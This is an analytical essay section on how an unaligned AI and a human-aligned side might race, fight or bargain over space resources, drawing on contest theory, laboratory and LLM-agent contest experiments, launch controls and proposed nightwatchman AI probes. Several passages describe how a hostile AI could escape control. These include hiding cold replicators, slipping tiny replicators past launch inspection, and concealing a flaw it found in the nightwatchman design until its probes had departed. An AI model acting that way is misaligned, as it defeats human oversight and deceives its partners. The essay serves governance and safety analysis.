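Even if flying fast took few resources, colonists could still waste resources competing for territory if arriving first did not settle who owned it. Wei Dai argued that colonists who could not gain by flying faster could still gain by sending more ships, including warships and escorts. He illustrated this with a simple game in which two equal rivals each spend half of what they own in one galaxy to compete for a second.

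Hanson assumes that attackers would usually use up more resources taking even a moderately developed oasis than they could gain from it. Distance gives this assumption some support, because a weapon fired from another star takes years to arrive and a spread-out defender can move in the meantime. But Hanson allows in the same chapter that long-range weapons able to destroy an oasis might require few resources. Such weapons would suit an attacker who only wanted to deny the oasis's resources to someone else, but wouldn't help one who wanted to take them.

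Defenders are weakest just after landing, and very fast probes make it more likely that a rival will arrive at that stage. A probe traveling to Andromeda at γ = 400 arrives only about 23 years before one at γ = 200, while a colony might take 40 years to develop. The rivals would then have reason to send enough force to win a fight over territory that is barely developed. In Hanson's model, seeds behind the leading edge also fight over newly occupied oases, and colonists stay longer at each stop to gather resources for weapons, sensors and maneuvering.

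Nobody has estimated how many resources such fighting would consume. It could use only a small share even if it happened everywhere, since the newest colonies have the fewest resources to commit. It could also become the largest use of resources in expansion if each side answered the other's reinforcements with more of its own. Better estimates of dust and rocket performance help least with this part of the dispute, because the answer depends on how two armed opponents respond to each other.

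### Rules set before departure

Although Sandberg finds that speed uses up few resources, he thinks settlement could still do harm, depending on how it happens. Nobody can enforce an agreement between colonies once they are far apart, so colonies that left with bad rules or none could waste a great deal before anyone could correct the mistake. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that robust international agreements, made far enough in advance, could turn an all-out race into a process with more cooperation and trade.

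Hanson expects the opportunity to last as long as the economy near Earth is growing or innovating rapidly, because richer and more advanced forces can then overtake anyone who leaves against the rules. Such reprisals become harder when growth slows, and once enough colonists with different goals have escaped, no central power can control the frontier by threats or rewards.

For fast probes, the opportunity could close much sooner. If a probe leaves at half the speed of light with a ten-year lead, a pursuer at 99% of light speed catches it a little over ten years after setting out. A probe that leaves at 99% can never be caught if nobody can go faster. An AI and a human-aligned side that wanted to avoid a wasteful race would therefore have to agree on rules before the first such launch and build them into the probes.

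## Contest games and laboratory contests

The amount of resources two armed rivals would use up in a struggle for the same stars depends on how each responds to the other's spending. Economists model this with contests, games in which players spend resources to win a prize and can't recover what they spend. Wei Dai's game about a second galaxy is a contest.

### Two players and a second galaxy

Two players, A and B, each own half of one galaxy, and the second galaxy is the same size as the first. A burns an amount c_A of its half on ships, and B burns c_B. Each wins a share of the second galaxy equal to its share of the total spending, so A ends with

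U_A = (0.5 − c_A) + c_A / (c_A + c_B).

Each extra unit that A spends wins it c_B/(c_A + c_B)² units of the second galaxy, so A gains by spending more while that figure is above 1. The players are identical and end up spending the same amount, c. The figure is then 1/(4c), which equals 1 when c = 0.25. Each player spends half of what it owned, wins half of the second galaxy and ends with 0.75. If they had agreed to split the second galaxy without a race, each would have had 1.

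Neither player can escape the loss by holding back alone. If A spends only 0.1 while B spends 0.25, A ends with 0.69. And if neither spends anything, either of them could take the whole second galaxy by sending a single ship. For this reason, as Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, pointed out, peace is never an equilibrium when the outcome depends on the ratio of the two sides' spending. (An equilibrium is a set of choices that no player can improve on alone.)

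A mediator who can't enforce agreements wouldn't help either. *Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness* (2026) proves that such a contest has only one equilibrium, even if a mediator coordinates the players with private recommendations. To do better, the players need a binding agreement or the prospect of meeting again.

### How decisive spending is

Dai's game is a special case of a contest that the economist Gordon Tullock described in 1980. A wins

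V × c_A^m / (c_A^m + c_B^m),

where V is the value of the prize and m measures how decisive spending is. With m = 1, a player that spends twice as much as its rival wins two thirds of the prize. With m = 2 it wins 80%, and with m = 0.5 only 59%.

The same calculation as before gives an equilibrium in which each player spends mV/4, so together they spend a fraction m/2 of the prize's value, which is all of it at m = 2. For m > 2, *The Complexity of Tullock Contests* (2024) shows that no equilibrium exists in which the players choose definite amounts, so they have to randomize.

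When m is extremely large, whoever spends slightly more takes everything. That resembles Sandberg's race below the speed ceiling, where the richer group's probes arrive first everywhere. Two equal players with enough resources would together waste, on average, the full value of the prize. At the ceiling, probes are more like lottery tickets, which corresponds to m = 1, and two equal players waste half the prize. More rivals increase the waste. *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (2026) gives a formula in which N equal players with m = 1 waste a fraction (N − 1)/N of the prize, which is two thirds for three players and 90% for ten.

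### What the players can afford

These formulas assume that the players can spend as much as they like, but players in a race into space usually start with far less than the prize is worth. Suppose the second galaxy is worth 10 instead of 1, with m = 1. Each player would like to burn 2.5 but has only 0.5. Klunover and Morgan (2018), in *A note on contests with a constrained choice set of effort*, proved that two identical players with limited choices still have an equilibrium, and that it lies near the one they would reach without limits. Here, the closest they can get is to burn everything they have. Each then ends with 5 instead of the 5.5 that an agreed split would give, so the race destroys 1/11 of the total.

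| Value of the prize, if the players own 1 between them | What each would burn without a limit | What each burns | Share of everything lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 17% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 25% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 33% |
| 10 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 9% |
| 100 | 25 | 0.5 | 1% |

The loss is greatest when the prize is worth twice what the players already own. Beyond that point, a larger prize makes the race more intense but proportionally less wasteful, because the players run out of resources to waste.

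The limit also holds if the race continues outward. Suppose each new ring of space contains ten times as much as everything inside it, and the players use up all they hold to compete for each ring. If they start with 1 unit, the first ring contains 10, the second 110 and the third 1,210. After each race, the players have used up everything inside the newest ring, which is always one eleventh of the total including that ring.

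This depends on the rings being wide. For a ring to contain ten times as much as everything inside it, its outer edge must be about 2.2 times as far away as its inner edge, and probes must be able to cross it in one hop. If each ring contained only as much as everything inside it, the players would have enough resources to compete fully for every ring. The total loss would be 25% after the first race and 37.5% after the second, approaching half as the races continued. Both calculations also assume that colonists can burn whatever they own before the next race begins, which may be physically impossible.

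### War over each destination

The budget limit fails if the players can use the prize to fight over it. In the example with a prize of 10, suppose each side settles half of the second galaxy and then builds weapons there to take the other half. *Economics of Conflict* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas 2006) reviews similar models, in which rivals fight over everything they produce. If each side's share of whatever remains equals its share of the weapons, each does best to turn half of its 5 into weapons. Counting what they burned in the race, the two sides have then lost 6 of the original 11, and each is left with 2.5 instead of 5.5. They lose just as much if they use the weapons only to bargain.

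Repeated battles can push the loss higher. According to *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026), the fraction of the prize that two sides lose through fighting a series of battles is always less than 1 − φ^L, where L is the smallest number of battles that could decide the contest and φ is a number below 1 that depends on how a single battle works. If φ were 0.5, the limit would be 50% for a single battle, 87.5% if at least three battles were needed and 97% if at least five were needed. The actual loss may be much smaller, partly because a side that has fallen behind has less reason to keep spending.

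An advantage for defenders reduces the waste. Suppose the defender keeps the territory with probability φ_D when both sides have equal forces, and that otherwise the contest has m = 1. Each side then spends φ_D(1 − φ_D)V. With no advantage (φ_D = 1/2), each spends the usual quarter of the prize. If the defender wins 90% of even fights, each side spends 9%, and if it wins 99%, each spends about 1%. So whether a star system is much easier to hold than to take affects the total loss more than most of the engineering details do.

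Peace is also possible if a side that spends nothing can still keep something. Hirshleifer compares the usual formula with one that depends on the difference between the two sides' forces. The difference formula suits conflicts with refuges, poor information or a victor who gets tired. In one of Hirshleifer's examples, two sides that both value the prize at 100 have no reason to arm. If one side values it at 400, that side spends about 66, while the other spends nothing and keeps a 7% share. People who valued distant stars much less than an AI did might also choose not to fight. Space has plenty of refuges, but a side that sends no probes to a galaxy gets none of it, so the difference formula fits wars over settled territory better than the race to settle.

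Garfinkel and Skaperdas explain that patience can make war more attractive, because a war can permanently change the balance of power, while a series of short truces leaves both sides paying for weapons. Suppose two equal rivals share an income of 1 a year and each spends 0.1 a year on arms, so each keeps 0.4. A war would cost them one year's income, and the winner would then take everything and no longer need arms. Each side has an even chance of winning, so after the first year war is worth an average of 0.5 a year to each. A side that doesn't mind risk therefore prefers war if it expects the rivalry to last more than five years. A settlement with an AI that plans for billions of years would have to remove the need to stay armed.

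Even without a decisive war, an armed standoff may not last. In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, Hirshleifer (1995) found that rivals who can seize each other's resources can coexist without a higher authority only if m is low enough that extra fighting effort brings strongly diminishing returns.

### When waste gives leverage

Because waste strengthens a threat only if an agreement would prevent it, its effect depends on whether the AI expects people to race even in peacetime. Suppose that a race would destroy a fraction w of the AI's stars, that the AI is sure one would follow a conflict, and that it puts the probability of a race in peacetime at q. With s again its share in peace and p its chance of winning a conflict, the AI keeps the peace if

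s(1 − qw) ≥ p(1 − w).

If q = 1, the waste cancels out and the AI demands a share of at least p, as if there were no race. With p = 0.6 and the 25% loss from Dai's game, that share is 60%. It falls to 51% if the AI thinks there is an even chance that people will race in peacetime, and to 45% if it is certain they will refrain. The human-aligned side's leverage comes from its offer to refrain, which is hard to believe because in Dai's game either player could take the whole second galaxy if the other refrained.

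The formula uses the same w in both cases, although an AI that had won on Earth would face a weaker opponent. A weak opponent can still do considerable damage if the prize is not too large. Suppose the AI's surviving enemies can spend only 1% of the prize's value, while the AI can spend as much as it likes. The AI does best by spending 9%. The enemies then win 10% of the prize, which leaves the AI 19% worse off than if they had not competed. If the prize is so large that both sides spend everything they have, the enemies lose this advantage and each side's share of the prize equals its share of the resources.

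Agreements are also much harder to reach with some opponents than with others. Carlsmith distinguishes races that leave every participant worse off from races that favor one set of values. In the first kind, everyone would prefer to stop, and the difficulty is making promises that hold. In the second, one side does better because of its values or what it is willing to do, so it has no reason to accept equal terms.

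In Dai's game, two ordinary players would each take any share of the second galaxy above 25% instead of racing, so they have a wide range of possible deals, including an equal split. If B instead has locust-like values and doesn't regard burning its own half as a loss, it spends all of its 0.5, and A's best response is to spend 0.21. B then wins 71% of the second galaxy, so it refuses an equal split. A would still prefer to give B 80% and save its own resources, since it would end with 0.7 instead of 0.59. An agreement is therefore possible, but it only reduces A's loss. Dai makes a similar point about threats, noting that a deal can avoid all waste and still favor whichever side is more willing to risk ruin.

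### What people do in contests

Experiments with human players suggest that real contests are more wasteful than the theory predicts. Millner and Pratt published the first laboratory test in 1989. Pairs of people bid for an $8 prize, and each person's chance of winning equaled their share of the total bids. The average bid was significantly higher than the equilibrium bid of $2. In *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, Sheremeta (2013) surveyed 30 studies of such contests and found significant overspending in 28. The median excess was 72%, and the range across the 28 studies was 10% to 256%. In some of them, people lost money on average.

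The excess was usually smaller in contests like Dai's. Sheremeta estimates that people overspend by about 22% when there are two players, a budget equal to the prize and a new opponent each round. In Dai's game, each player would then burn 0.305 and end with 0.695. At the median excess of 72%, each would end with 0.57, and if they burned twice the equilibrium amount, they would gain nothing from the second galaxy.

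People overspent more when they had more rivals. In one experiment the excess was 30% with two players, 61% with four and 230% with nine. Tighter budgets reduced overspending. In four-player contests for a prize of 120, where the equilibrium bid was 22.5, players bid 29.3 on average when each had 60 to spend and 21.0 when each had 40. Sheremeta attributes this partly to mistakes, since a confused player who bids at random will bid more on average with a larger budget. The exact relationship between budgets and overspending is less clear. Chowdhury and Moffatt, in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, reanalyzed the same studies and noted that Sheremeta assumed the relationship was linear, while another experiment had found that overspending rises and then falls as budgets grow.

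Mistakes explain only part of the overspending. More than 40% of the participants in one experiment paid to compete for a prize worth nothing, and those who bid more for it also tended to bid more for real prizes. In another experiment, 67% behaved as if they wanted to earn more than their opponents, not just to earn a lot. An AI might make fewer mistakes, but one that enjoyed winning for its own sake would overspend for the same reason these people did.

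Several changes brought spending down. People bid closer to equilibrium when they received a share of the prize instead of a chance to win all of it, which is encouraging because a galaxy's stars are easy to divide. Pairs who made decisions together spent 25% less than individuals. When two competitors could talk to each other, they usually agreed to spend almost nothing. Some avoided the contest by offering side payments or flipping a coin, even when nothing bound them to honor the result. But the participants competed for small sums and could not attack each other. In a later survey, *Experimental Research on Contests*, Sheremeta (2018) reports that overspending is still the usual finding, although most predictions about what raises or lowers spending hold up.

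A reputation for overspending could even help the human-aligned side. If the AI in Dai's game expects people to spend 0.43, 72% above equilibrium, its best response is to cut its own spending to 0.23. The AI then ends with 0.62 instead of 0.75, while people end with 0.73. People would lose very little by overspending, and the AI would have more reason to offer them good terms for calling off the race.

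### Contests with AI agents

There is little evidence about how AIs behave in contests, and it is recent. Teo's *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (May 2026) reviewed 15 studies that compared language models with people in strategic games and found none on contests of this type. In games where players guess numbers, the models came closer to the equilibrium than people did. In games where players divide money, the models tended to split it more equally than people, which is further from the equilibrium. They also cooperated more than people in several versions of the prisoner's dilemma.

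Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, had agents running on Google's Gemini Pro play a contest with the same formula as Dai's. The prize was worth 2, so the equilibrium bid was 0.5, which left each agent with a profit of 0.5. Agents told to maximize their profit in the current round settled at this equilibrium. In another version, the agents played ten rounds. Their instructions explained that everyone would gain if they all bid less, and recommended signaling with a low bid and punishing anyone who took advantage. These agents lowered their bids and approached the best joint outcome, in which bids of 0.1 left each with a profit of 0.9. Since the instructions gave them the strategy, the experiment shows that they could carry out a truce but provides little evidence about whether they would think of one.

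The cooperation was also fragile. In a related game in which two firms choose how much to produce, an agent cheated slightly in the ninth of ten rounds and fully in the last. Agents who could see only the total of all choices did not cooperate reliably. Both problems could arise in a race for space, because launching a probe that nobody can catch would be the last round, and launches may be hard to observe.

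Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, tested a harsher game with four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In each period, two agents chose whether to attack, and the game ended as soon as either did. Attacking a peaceful opponent was the best outcome and being attacked while doing nothing was the worst, but both agents preferred lasting peace to a mutual attack. They didn't know how long the game would last. Of 80 games, 65% ended in war, nearly always in the first period. With three agents the figure was 81%, and when two agents knew there would be exactly ten periods, every game ended in war. When the agents could send each other messages, the share of games ending in war fell to 42.5%, though they were free to break their promises.

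People have also competed directly against AI agents, though not ones based on language models. In *Opposite effects of human and optimising-machine labels on escalation*, Ferraz and Houf (2026) recruited 1,395 people for 30 rounds of a live auction in which both bidders paid their final bids and only the higher bidder won 100 points. This rule can draw players into bidding more than the prize is worth, because a player who has bid 95 against 100 loses 95 by giving up but only 5 by bidding 105 and winning. The median pair had an average closing price of 50, and 14% of pairs averaged more than the prize was worth.

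Ferraz and Houf varied what they told people about their opponents independently of who those opponents were. The median price rose by 6.7 points when people read that the opponent was or might be human, and fell by 8.8 when they read that it was or might be an AI trained to play optimally. So people may compete less fiercely with an AI simply because they believe it plays well, which would weaken a threat to race it no matter what.

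Actually facing an AI also lowered prices, but both players finished with a profit in only 5% of pairs that included an AI, compared with 15% of human pairs. Two people sometimes took turns winning cheaply, while pairs with an AI seldom did. The researchers attribute this to the agents' training data, in which only 28 of 206 human pairs had ended with both players in profit, too few for the agents to learn to take turns.

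## Blocking expansion before and after launch

A human-aligned side that expected to lose a race to the stars could threaten to block the AI's expansion. It could try to stop the AI's launches from Earth, its industry elsewhere in the solar system, its probes as they left for other stars, or its settlements once the probes arrived. Blocking the AI would leave the stars intact, but a single failure might let it expand.

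### Launches from Earth

Nearly everything that reaches space today leaves on a large rocket from a known site. To stop the AI at launch, people would have to inspect every payload and be able to shoot down any rocket they had not inspected. If the AI had already won on Earth, only interceptors it had failed to find could shoot down its rockets, and these would probably be waiting in orbit. Traffic is also growing quickly. Brookings' *AI drives new opportunities and risks in space* estimates that about 15,000 satellites are in orbit and projects 100,000 by 2030.

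Inspectors could not count on a replicator being large. Armstrong and Sandberg's figures for one range from 30 grams to 500 tons. A 500-ton replicator would fill several of today's biggest rockets, but a 30-gram one could fit inside any satellite. Once the machine is working, its starting size hardly matters to the AI. To grow to the mass of Mercury, a 500-ton replicator has to double 59 times and a 30-gram one 83 times, so at one doubling a year the smaller one would get there only 24 years later. Nobody can build either machine today, and the first ones will probably be closer to 500 tons, so inspection should work best early on.

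Machines that copy themselves also recover quickly from losses. If people destroyed 99.9% of the AI's machines in space, the survivors would need ten doublings to make up the loss. If only one machine in a billion survived, recovery would take thirty doublings, or 30 years at one doubling a year. In that time, the AI would lose about 90 of the 20 billion galaxies it could have reached.

So if space is empty and unguarded, a threat to deny expansion is worth roughly the chance that nothing gets through. In the earlier example, where the AI has a 60% chance of winning a conflict and is offered 30% of the stars, it would have to put that chance at 50% or more to accept. If it can send a thousand probes, each with the same independent chance of escaping, each probe's chance must be no more than about one in 1,400. With a million probes, the limit is about one in 1.4 million. Real failures would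 probably come in groups, because a method that evades one sensor evades every sensor of the same design.

A newly escaped probe is weak, and defenders might find it before it multiplies, since working factories give off heat. But an idle replicator can stay cold. The AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025), writing about war between galaxies, recommends that defenders keep spare factories switched off on obscure orbits, where an enemy would struggle to find them. An AI could hide a replicator the same way. If it waited a century, it would lose about 300 galaxies, and people would have to keep searching the whole time.

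### Industry in the solar system

*Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI* argues that people could lose everything if they guard Earth but leave the rest of the solar system alone. The essay describes a world with several superintelligent AIs, some of which defend humanity under orders from companies, armies or governments that may have no mandate to settle space. A hostile AI that escapes into space could use the materials there to build a laser with a beam wider than Earth, or steer a large space rock toward the planet. The essay proposes a general rule that defenders must use enough of the available resources to beat any weapon that somebody could build from the rest.

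The energy figures support this worry. Earth intercepts about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output, so an AI that beamed a billionth of that output at Earth would more than triple the energy the planet receives. If a third of the captured sunlight became useful power, as Armstrong and Sandberg assume, the collectors powering this beam from Mercury's distance from the Sun would need an area somewhat smaller than Earth's land surface. Making them half a millimeter thick would use up an iron asteroid about five kilometers across.

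A commenter replied that structures in space are easy to break. Tiny pieces of debris can destroy a satellite, and a defensive AI on Earth might wreck a huge, thin laser with a far cheaper projectile. The commenter expected Earth to have the advantage at first but lose it later, because collectors around the Sun can produce vastly more energy than anything on Earth. The essay's author tended to agree but thought the original argument still applied to an AI that built up its resources farther away.

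Travel times support the author's argument. On a fuel-saving path, a spacecraft from Earth takes about three and a half months to reach Mercury's orbit and 15 months to reach the middle of the asteroid belt. If the AI's industry doubled every month, it would grow about elevenfold during the first trip and more than 30,000-fold during the second. Faster interceptors would help, but telescopes and weapons already spread around the solar system would help much more, and the human-aligned side would need industry in space too to have them.

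The side that controls most of the Sun's power might also decide every later contest. *How to make the future better* warns that a country or company that seized unowned resources in the solar system could turn a temporary lead in technology into permanent material superiority, with perhaps a billion times as much energy. The value of a head start depends on how fast industry grows. A side that begins a year early has twice its rival's industry if industry doubles every year, and about 4,000 times as much if it doubles every month. Position also matters, because collectors closer to the Sun can shade those farther out.

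No one is certain to get such a lead. Factories that can copy themselves in space can also do so on Earth, so every power with the technology would probably be expanding already, and none would choose to wait a year. Growth on Earth might settle the contest before anyone got far into space, or a much more intelligent side might beat one with much more energy. These are good reasons to doubt that the first builder of solar collectors wins automatically, but they do not justify leaving the solar system to an AI, since they would apply equally to the people trying to catch up with it.

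If the human-aligned side controlled the Sun's power, it would have strong control over fast launches. At 80% of the speed of light, one of the 15-tonne probes in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan carries about as much energy as the world now uses in a year and a half, and an AI could hardly gather that much in secret. Slow launches would be harder to control, because a one-tonne probe travelling at 1% of the speed of light carries only as much energy as a large power station produces in 52 days. It would reach the nearest star in about 425 years and could build everything there that people had prevented the AI from building in the solar system.

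### After the probes leave

No later probe can catch one that is already traveling at the highest possible speed. Light can, but a beam sent a year after a probe traveling at 99% of light speed would probably miss. The beam would take 99 years to catch up, and in that time a sideways drift of one meter per second would carry the probe about three million kilometers from its expected position, or eight times the distance from Earth to the Moon.

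Each probe that gets away leaves the human-aligned side with less to threaten. Let e be the fraction of the stars that the AI's departed probes will settle whatever happens. In a conflict the AI keeps e and has a probability p of winning the rest as well, minus whatever the threat removes. As before, d is the fraction the threat would remove and r is the probability the AI gives to its success. The AI then keeps the peace only if its total share s satisfies

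s ≥ e + p(1 − e)(1 − rd).

With p = 0.6 and a threat strong enough to halve the AI's demand at the start (rd = 0.5), its demand rises as follows.

| Stars the AI's departed probes will settle (e) | Least the AI accepts in total |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| 20% | 44% |
| 50% | 65% |
| 90% | 93% |

Rewarding an unaligned AI's good behavior with permission to launch weakens the threat to block its expansion. Once the human-aligned side has let the AI's probes leave for their share of the stars, it can no longer use that share to influence the AI. An AI that received its whole share at once would therefore have nothing left to lose by attacking for more.

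Cosmic expansion makes it even harder to enforce an agreement from home. It matters little to a pursuer that sets out promptly, but it matters a lot if people wait to hear whether a distant colony has kept its promises. The probe has to travel out, the news has to come back, and the response has to travel out. The three trips together can cover at most 16.5 billion light-years, the distance light can still travel. For probes close to the speed of light, this limits enforcement to a third of that distance, and so to one twenty-seventh of the volume. In more than 96% of the galaxies the AI could settle, a response sent from home after news of a violation could never arrive.

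### Holding a settled star

If people can't stop the AI's probes on the way, they could still try to stop them on arrival or drive them out afterward. Whether that would work depends on defense dominance, a condition in which holding a star system takes far fewer resources than capturing it. The commenter on Carlsmith's talk thought this was about 80% likely, meaning roughly that whoever reaches some resources first can easily defend them from others who want them. The commenter argued that things in space are far away and take a lot of resources to reach, so an attacker has to use far more than a defender who is already there. The 80% is a personal estimate supported only by this short argument.

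Millidge makes a much fuller case by imagining a war between the Milky Way and Andromeda, which are 2.5 million light-years apart. Each galaxy belongs to a single civilization that has reached the limits of technology and can use the energy of all its stars. The attacker has three kinds of weapon.

A laser beam arrives without warning because nothing travels faster than light. But an attacker 2.5 million light-years away sees the Milky Way as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to get there. The attacker can hit stars and planets, because their orbits are predictable, but can't reliably hit a habitat that has changed course at random during those five million years.

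Projectiles traveling at close to the speed of light can hit moving targets by steering as they approach, but they also give the defender time to respond. At 90% of light speed, a projectile that the defender sees at launch arrives more than 250,000 years after the warning. The defender could deflect it instead of destroying it. A laser that gave it a sideways speed of one meter per second a year before impact would make it miss by about 32,000 kilometers, unless the projectile had enough fuel to correct its path.

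Invasion ships have to slow down, so they must carry fuel for braking and burn it where the defender can see it, possibly for thousands of years. The few that survive have to build an industry from nothing in a galaxy where the defender already controls the accessible material.

Some of Millidge's laser figures are too favorable to the attacker. A beam of 10³⁵ watts would take about a millisecond, not 10 microseconds, to deliver the energy needed to break up Earth. A laser array would have to be around 100 million kilometers wide, not the thousands of kilometers the essay mentions, to focus infrared light on an area a few hundred kilometers across in Andromeda. A civilization that had surrounded its stars with collectors could probably build one that large, and the argument depends on the time lag rather than on these figures.

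Defense requires sacrifices even on this account. Millidge's defenders scatter their people and machines among billions of moving habitats, which they fuel with hydrogen taken from the stars. They give up some energy efficiency, and their largest computers run more slowly because the parts are farther apart. The commenter on Carlsmith's talk raised the same problem as a major counterargument: if the most efficient structures can't dodge quickly enough, a defender must either lose them or do without them. A civilization that stays clustered around its stars, however, might not survive the first strike.

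The attacker's best option may be to send replicators, which also make denial hard. If a few slipped through a damaged sensor network, they could multiply inside the defender's galaxy and aim weapons from nearby. The podcast host Rob Wiblin, who retold Millidge's analysis in a video recorded in March 2026, thinks defenders could find and destroy such probes, but only if their system worked almost perfectly, even under bombardment.

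The case is also weakest where an AI and people would first meet. They would begin in one solar system and then share one galaxy, and Millidge thinks attack and defense are much more evenly matched over such distances. Weapons aimed at a neighboring star rely on information that is only years or decades old. Defenders would keep a small advantage if they were as careful as the ones in the intergalactic war, but new colonies would have had little time to scatter or build sensors. Carlsmith says people often tell him they are confident that space warfare favors the defender, and their confidence surprises him. It seems reasonable for two prepared galaxies, but much less so for the first few thousand years after a launch.

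If defense dominance holds, people who settled a galaxy before the AI could keep it out permanently with modest forces, but a galaxy the AI settled first would be equally safe from them. By Millidge's reasoning, an AI that wanted paperclips would make more of them by staying at home than by invading its neighbors, so people who still held territory when the settling ended would have less to fear from it. Defense dominance would also undermine any plan to let the AI expand and correct the result later. Another commenter on Carlsmith's talk concluded that a launch may be impossible to reverse whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. If attackers have it, colonies that grow apart could later destroy each other, and if defenders have it, nobody can intervene when a colony starts causing terrible suffering.

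Defense dominance would, however, help a peace agreement that divides the stars. One danger of dividing them is that an AI could use its share to build weapons and take the rest. If defense is dominant, the AI would gain little by trying and would have less reason to fear that people would take its share.

### Agreeing on shares before launch

Because so much leverage disappears at launch, several writers want the parties to agree beforehand on how to divide the stars. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* warns that an agreement covering all of humanity could be far harder to reach once different groups have rushed to settle space independently.

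In one ending of the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, an aligned AI and a misaligned one bargain instead of fighting. Such a deal makes the most sense if the misaligned AI cares much more about distant resources than people do. Characters in a scenario behave as they are written to, so a scenario can show that a bargain is coherent but provides little evidence that a real AI would accept one or keep to it.

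*AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026 as a recommendation rather than a prediction, has the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. Its supplement on space proposes giving everyone an equal share of the reachable universe, about one ten-billionth each, which they could sell. No one could use a share for slavery or torture. The supplement acknowledges that those terms are hard to define and says advanced AI will hopefully help.

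In the discussion of *AI 2040*, one reader objected to giving large parts of the universe to religious fundamentalists and other fanatics. Another replied that agreements to tolerate one another have worked better than religious wars, and that few settlers would keep the same dogma for thousands of years. The first was not convinced, and a third asked what would stop believers from telling their AIs to keep them faithful forever. A treaty that gave an unaligned AI 30% of the stars would raise the same question of what an owner may do with its share, and people would know even less about what the AI would want.

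The supplement also considers handing out resources in stages, with 10% at once, 10% after a century, 10% after a millennium and so on. It discusses this for human owners, but stages would also help with the loss of leverage after launch. Suppose the AI is to receive 30% of the stars in ten equal installments and has a 60% chance of winning a conflict. Before the first installment, a threat must reach rd = 0.5 to deter it. If only the AI's probes leave, the requirement rises to 0.71 after five installments and 0.93 after nine. But if people settle their 70% in step with the AI, and neither side can take what the other has settled, the requirement stays at 0.5, because the number of stars still in dispute falls in proportion to the installments still to come.

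The supplement points out that people who expect their shares to depend on their bargaining power will spend the period of rapid AI progress trying to gain power instead of cooperating to reduce risk. An unaligned AI would have the same incentive. Agreeing on the shares early would reduce it, though an AI that later became much stronger could still demand to renegotiate.

*On Owning Galaxies* questions whether property claims would mean anything after superintelligence, arguing that human existence depends on many specific conditions and that most goals an AI might have would lead it to wipe people out. In a reply under the essay, a defender of planning for property rights conceded that if AI is misaligned, "obviously nobody gets anything." That is true of an AI that nobody can resist, but one that could lose a war might respect a boundary for the same reason hostile countries do, without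 believing that anyone has a right to a galaxy.

Somebody still has to enforce the boundary in places that messages from home can't reach in time. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes that every probe leaving the solar system carry a superintelligent AI to enforce a narrow set of rules, an idea that the *AI 2040* supplement mentions in passing. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state", a government that only protects people and their property and enforces contracts. Forethought argues that punishment after the fact can't work between galaxies, because neighbors might take millions of years to learn of a conquest, and each would prefer to strengthen its own defenses and let somebody else punish the conqueror.

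The nightwatchman would keep a decisive military advantage inside its colony. It would monitor heavy industry and the creation of new superintelligent AIs, and stop any probe from leaving without a copy of the nightwatchman on board. It would also enforce limits on wasteful racing, and could guarantee contracts between distant colonies. In Forethought's example, somebody on Earth and somebody in Andromeda agree to use resources for each other's benefit. Without a local enforcer, the one on Earth could keep the agreement for two million years before learning that the other had never begun. Legitimate authorities could change the nightwatchman's rules by sending an update.

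Forethought admits that this would be a lock-in, which later generations might be unable to undo. Overly broad rules could prevent moral progress, and colonies would be able to get around rules that were too narrow or too easy to change. Forethought therefore suggests delaying launches until people have thought the rules through. The delay would put very few galaxies out of reach. The nightwatchmen could also switch themselves off once cosmic expansion had separated the galaxies, but nothing would then prevent a colony from causing suffering within its own galaxy.

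Surveillance is another drawback. The nightwatchman would have to watch for attempts to build superweapons, launch spacecraft or disable the nightwatchman itself, which might require monitoring every large industrial facility. Some people would value such a future less because they care about privacy or self-government. Forethought thinks provably secure AI with a precisely limited task will probably be possible one day. It says it would probably oppose the plan without strong guarantees that the nightwatchman would enforce only its narrow rules.

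An error in the design could also affect every colony at once. Suppose any design has a 1% chance of a fatal flaw. If all the probes share one design, there is a 1% chance that every nightwatchman fails. If ten independent designs each guard a tenth of the colonies, all ten would almost never fail together, but the chance that at least one fails rises to 9.6%. Using ten designs is better if a rogue colony can take only its own region, but a single design is better if one rogue colony could ruin everything, which is the danger that most concerns Forethought.

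Forethought designed the proposal to deal with colonies that drift from humanity's rules, not a treaty with an unaligned AI. In a treaty, the AI would want to inspect the nightwatchman too, since it would have to trust the machine to restrain people and the AI equally strictly. If the AI were the better engineer, its inspection might reveal a flaw that its human partners had missed, and it might keep quiet about the flaw until the probes had left.

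The plan also fails wherever a probe travels without a nightwatchman, so it still needs launch controls, which are hard to make perfect. But an unguarded probe is much less dangerous if guarded probes are already on their way. An unguarded probe travelling to the nearest star at 1% of the speed of light would arrive after 425 years and might need 40 more to build launchers. By then, guarded probes sent from the Sun at 99% of light speed would hold, or be about to reach, every star within 460 light-years, and probes from the new colony could not overtake them. The nightwatchmen on the guarded probes could hold the AI's share of the stars as well as humanity's, and hand over the AI's share only if it had kept the peace.

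## Threats to destroy the resources of space

A human-aligned side that can't outrun an AI or stop its launches could still threaten to leave it no useful resources. It might use up the star systems it owns before the AI can capture them, or wreck stars that nobody has reached yet. Using up one's own resources to keep them from an enemy is a well-understood tactic, as armies have burned their own crops for centuries, but wrecking distant stars may not be physically possible.

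### Burning what one already holds

In his analysis of space races, Sandberg assumes that nobody can take a star system that somebody else has claimed, and defends this with a scorched-earth argument. A civilization that can turn matter into energy could dissipate its resources instead of letting an invader have them. The invader would have used up ships and fuel and gained nothing, so one that wanted only resources would stay away. The argument doesn't work against an invader with other goals. For example, an AI that wanted to get rid of a future rival might count an empty system as a success.

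This threat is easy to believe because the owner carries it out only when about to lose the system anyway, and so gives up nothing it could have kept.

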